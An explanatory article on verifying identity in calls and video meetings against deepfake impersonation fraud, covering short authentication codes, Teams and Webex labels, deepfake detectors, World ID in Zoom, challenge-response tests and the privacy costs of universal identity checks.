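People who can't meet to compare safety numbers can compare a shorter code during the call. In ZRTP, a protocol for encrypted calls, both phones may display two words, which the callers read to each other to check that they match. The words represent 16 bits, so an interceptor who has set up a separate key with each phone has a 1 in 65,536 chance of a match. The protocol makes the phones commit to their keys before revealing them, which prevents the interceptor from trying many keys until the words match. Zoom's end-to-end encrypted meetings have a similar code, which the host can read out.

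*Wiretapping via Mimicry* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2014) tested two ways for an interceptor to fake the spoken codes with off-the-shelf speech software. One rearranged recordings of a victim reading earlier codes. The other used less than three minutes of the victim's ordinary speech to produce new codes in the same voice. Tests with 30 people and with automatic detection showed that the attacks worked against codes made of numbers, words or short sentences.

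*On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (2015), by the same researchers, also found that participants failed to detect between a quarter and a half of the simulated attacks and rejected about a quarter of the honest sessions.

Voice cloning has improved greatly since then, so imitating a spoken code should now be easier. But the interceptor still has to control the connection between two people who are trying to reach each other. An intelligence agency might do that, but a fraudster could much more easily open a new account, which the codes can't expose.

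### Who vouches for people in a meeting

Meeting platforms can do more than messaging apps to verify names, because employers already issue accounts to their staff. If Arup's finance chief signs in to a meeting through the company's identity system, the platform can rely on Arup to confirm the name.

| Check | Who vouches | What others learn | Use between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's sign-in | The employer | Usually a name and whether the person is an outsider | Works best if both companies have agreed to trust each other |
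| Code sent by email | Whoever controls the email address | The organiser learns the address | Works for anyone with email |
| Certificate in an encrypted meeting | The certificate's issuer | The name or email address in the certificate | Works if the platform accepts the issuer |
| World ID | Tools for Humanity, which runs the enrolment system | That a human who matches an enrolment passed a check | Works for anyone who has enrolled |

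Microsoft Teams does not label people from the organiser's own organisation, but it labels others "External" or "Unverified", according to the University of Oregon's *External and unverified tags in Microsoft Teams*. Colleagues who join through a link without signing in are also labelled "Unverified", according to a support answer from Microsoft (2024). They therefore get the same label as strangers, which gives people a reason to ignore it.

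The labels describe each participant's relationship with the organiser, so they could mislead someone in a meeting that fraudsters have arranged. If the Arup fraudsters had used Teams and signed in the fake colleagues through an organisation they had created with a name similar to Arup's, Teams would have labelled the genuine employee as an outsider and left the fake colleagues unlabelled.

The two companies also have to trust each other. Topedia's *Email verification for anonymous participants in Teams Meetings* (2025) notes that Teams treats participants as anonymous if the organiser's company trusts their company but not the other way round. A bank's staff might sign in properly and still join a client's meeting as anonymous guests. The bank's Teams labels also wouldn't carry over if the meeting moved to Zoom.

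**Emailed codes.** Microsoft Teams can email anonymous guests a one-time code that they must enter before joining. Administrators set this separately for each organiser, according to Microsoft's *Manage anonymous participant access to Teams meetings, webinars, and town halls*. The code proves that the guest can read a particular mailbox. That helps if the organiser knows the right address, but a fraudster can pass the check with an address at a domain that resembles the company's.

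**Certified identities.** Participants normally rely on the platform's server to report who has signed in. Cisco's Webex can instead require each device to present a certificate naming its user, and the other devices check that certificate themselves. Because the meeting is end-to-end encrypted, someone who broke into the server could not watch it or easily pass off a stranger as the finance chief. As with signed phone calls, the certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's identity checks.

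Microsoft planned to let other companies' deepfake detectors work in Teams from November 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors*). The detectors would analyse audio and video during a meeting and show warnings on screen. *Microsoft Teams terá ferramenta contra deepfakes em reuniões* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026) adds that Teams would also get a built-in check for participants posing as executives or colleagues. If that check compares guests' names with the staff directory, it could catch an impostor even when the fake video is flawless.

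Pindrop sells a detector for Teams, Zoom and Webex that looks for synthetic voices and face swaps, tries to confirm that the right person is present, and flags suspicious locations. The company claims to detect up to 99 per cent of synthetic audio, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop makes Pulse for Meetings deepfake detection tool generally available*. That rate doesn't show how often the product would flag honest participants. *The Threat of Real Time Deepfakes* (2023) points out that compression on calls weakens the traces detectors look for, and that attackers can alter a deepfake so that a detector classifies it as real.

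A detector that runs on a server needs access to the meeting's unencrypted video. A company that wants end-to-end encryption may therefore have to run the detector on a participant's device instead.

### Proof of personhood in Zoom

Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a real person, usually without identifying them. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, does this with the Orb, a device that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they have not enrolled before. The person then receives a World ID.

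World ID became generally available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains that the software compares three images: the one the Orb took, a new selfie from the person's phone, and frames from the Zoom video. If they match, everyone in the meeting sees a "Human" badge on the person's video. The Orb image is a signed copy stored on the person's phone, and Zoom (2026) states that neither it nor the other participants receive any personal data.

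This test is harder to pass than one that judges only whether a face looks real. Someone imitating an enrolled finance chief would need to produce a convincing video and also match the Orb image stored on the chief's phone.

But one check keeps the badge active on a Zoom account for 24 hours, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. A fraudster could enrol and pass the check with their own face, then turn on a face swap. *The Threat of Real Time Deepfakes* describes the same weakness in detectors that run only before a call. Zoom lets participants request a new check during a meeting, which should expose the swap if someone does so.

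The badge also shows only that a participant is human, which is not enough for someone in the Arup employee's position. The employee needed to know that the person giving instructions was the finance chief, and the fraudsters were human too. Proof of personhood is more useful when combined with an employer's sign-in, which links the account to the finance chief. The face match then makes it harder for someone with a stolen password to use that account.

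Participants have to pass the check before joining only if the host turns on that requirement, and fraudsters hosting their own meeting would leave it off. The employee might then notice the missing badges, but only if colleagues normally had them.

Few companies seem to use the system so far. Torpey cites a report by The Block that World's bank customers were still unnamed at the October launch. Pantera Capital and the crypto arm of Bain Capital, both linked to the first group of partners, had also bought World's digital currency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

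### Asking the caller to do something difficult

A participant can also test a caller without any identity system, by asking them to do something that live imitation software handles badly. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed this as a "deepfake Turing test". It argued that defenders would have the advantage because inventing new challenges is easier than improving the software.

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) developed the idea for voice calls. The caller has to perform a task, and software looks for distortions in the result. A second program compares the voice before and during the task, to stop the caller from switching off the voice converter for a few seconds. A third checks that the caller did the task.

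Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues ran a much larger test in *PITCH* (2024). They recorded 100 people performing 20 tasks, such as whispering or speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth, and used the 18,600 recordings to make 1.6 million imitations. They then measured how often a detector rated an imitation as more suspicious than a genuine recording. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The detector scored 56 per cent on ordinary speech and 88.7 per cent with the ten best tasks.

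The team then gave people a more difficult set of samples, and participants working alone classified 72.6 per cent correctly. In a later test with the best tasks, seeing the detector's verdict raised their accuracy to 79.4 per cent, and letting the detector decide when they were unsure raised it to 84.5 per cent. The detector alone reached 87.7 per cent. Mittal and colleagues still prefer to keep people involved, although in their experiment this lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

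Their results also undermine the claim that defenders can easily stay ahead. The voice converter they used made six of the nine tasks in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* ineffective about a year after that paper appeared. It is unclear how many of Mittal and colleagues' tasks would still work against 2026 converters. The researchers also made the imitations from recordings, so the study doesn't show how the tasks would perform on live calls over poor connections.

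Firc and colleagues provide more recent evidence for video from a face-swap test. In each session, the caller held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine actions. The table shows how often their detector would rate a face swap as more suspicious than a genuine caller doing the same kind of action.

| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 84.7% | 91.0% |
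| Changing expression | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| Turning or leaning the head | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Covering part of the face | 88.2% | 84.0% |
| Two actions together | 93.2% | 86.7% |

The test was small, so most of the differences between actions could be due to chance. The clearest difference is that the score was lower when callers using FaceFusion covered their faces, though the researchers call even this result exploratory.

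Combining the actions worked better than any single one. Averaged over all the actions in a session, the score was 98.8 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for holding still. Some of this gain may come from watching the caller for longer, since the caller held still for only two seconds.

The impostors also took longer to pass the system's check, typically 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the tool, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine callers. The software and virtual camera caused part of the delay, so faster equipment would reduce the difference.

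The two public tools that Firc and colleagues tested in 2026 still had trouble with a series of random movements, but both have existed since at least 2023. Newer systems that animate a whole person from one picture may do better or fail in different ways.

Some tests require no action from the caller. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) displays a pattern on the caller's screen and looks for its reflection in the caller's eyes. Any participant can show the pattern by sharing their screen. The evidence for this test comes mainly from simulations. *Shaking the Fake* makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the face in the video moves accordingly. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) tracks the caller's gaze to detect deepfakes in one-to-one calls.

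Challenges are unfair to some honest callers. A person with a stiff neck may be unable to turn it far enough, and a patient who speaks through a synthetic voice may be unable to whisper. Challenges are also awkward, because few junior employees would ask a finance chief to cup a hand over the mouth. But even a simple request to wave would expose a recording like those the police described in the Arup case.

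### Should everyone on a call have to prove who they are?

Supporters of a universal identity system argue that people can't rely on detecting fakes as the fakes improve. A cryptographic proof of identity doesn't get weaker when a cloned voice gets better. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the spread of AI agents is leading companies to ask whether a human is behind an online interaction at all. World has made its identity protocol open source so that any app can use it, which could give people one proof that works on many platforms.

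The potential savings are hard to estimate. Zoom cites a Deloitte forecast that AI-enabled fraud in the United States could grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The Next Web (2026) puts businesses' losses to deepfake fraud at over $200 million in the first quarter of 2025, or about $800 million a year at that rate. The two figures cover different kinds of fraud, and only some of the fraud in each would involve a live call.

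Privacy regulators have objected to how World collects its data. Torpey reports that in 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning because its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete biometric data after finding that it had obtained people's consent by offering them digital currency. The Philippine regulator reached a similar conclusion about consent and ordered the project to stop.

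World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, answers that people don't have to give the company their photos, and points to its open-source code. Keeping the image on the user's phone reduces the danger of a central store of faces. But it doesn't ensure that people consent freely, and World now offers to install Orbs in its customers' offices. An employee whose manager wants everyone to enrol may find it as hard to refuse as someone who needs the money.

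A universal requirement would also exclude people. World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios, and some people have no Orb nearby or no suitable phone. Others, such as members of addiction support groups, have good reasons to stay unidentified. Proof of personhood protects them better than a system based on legal names, because it doesn't have to reveal who they are. For the same reason, it does little to stop one human from impersonating another.

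Companies can prevent frauds like the one against Arup without identifying everybody. An employer can require its staff to sign in for meetings about money and a second person to confirm large transfers through a separate channel. Checking with the real finance chief would have stopped the transfers, however convincing the meeting was, without requiring an iris scan from the chief or the employee.
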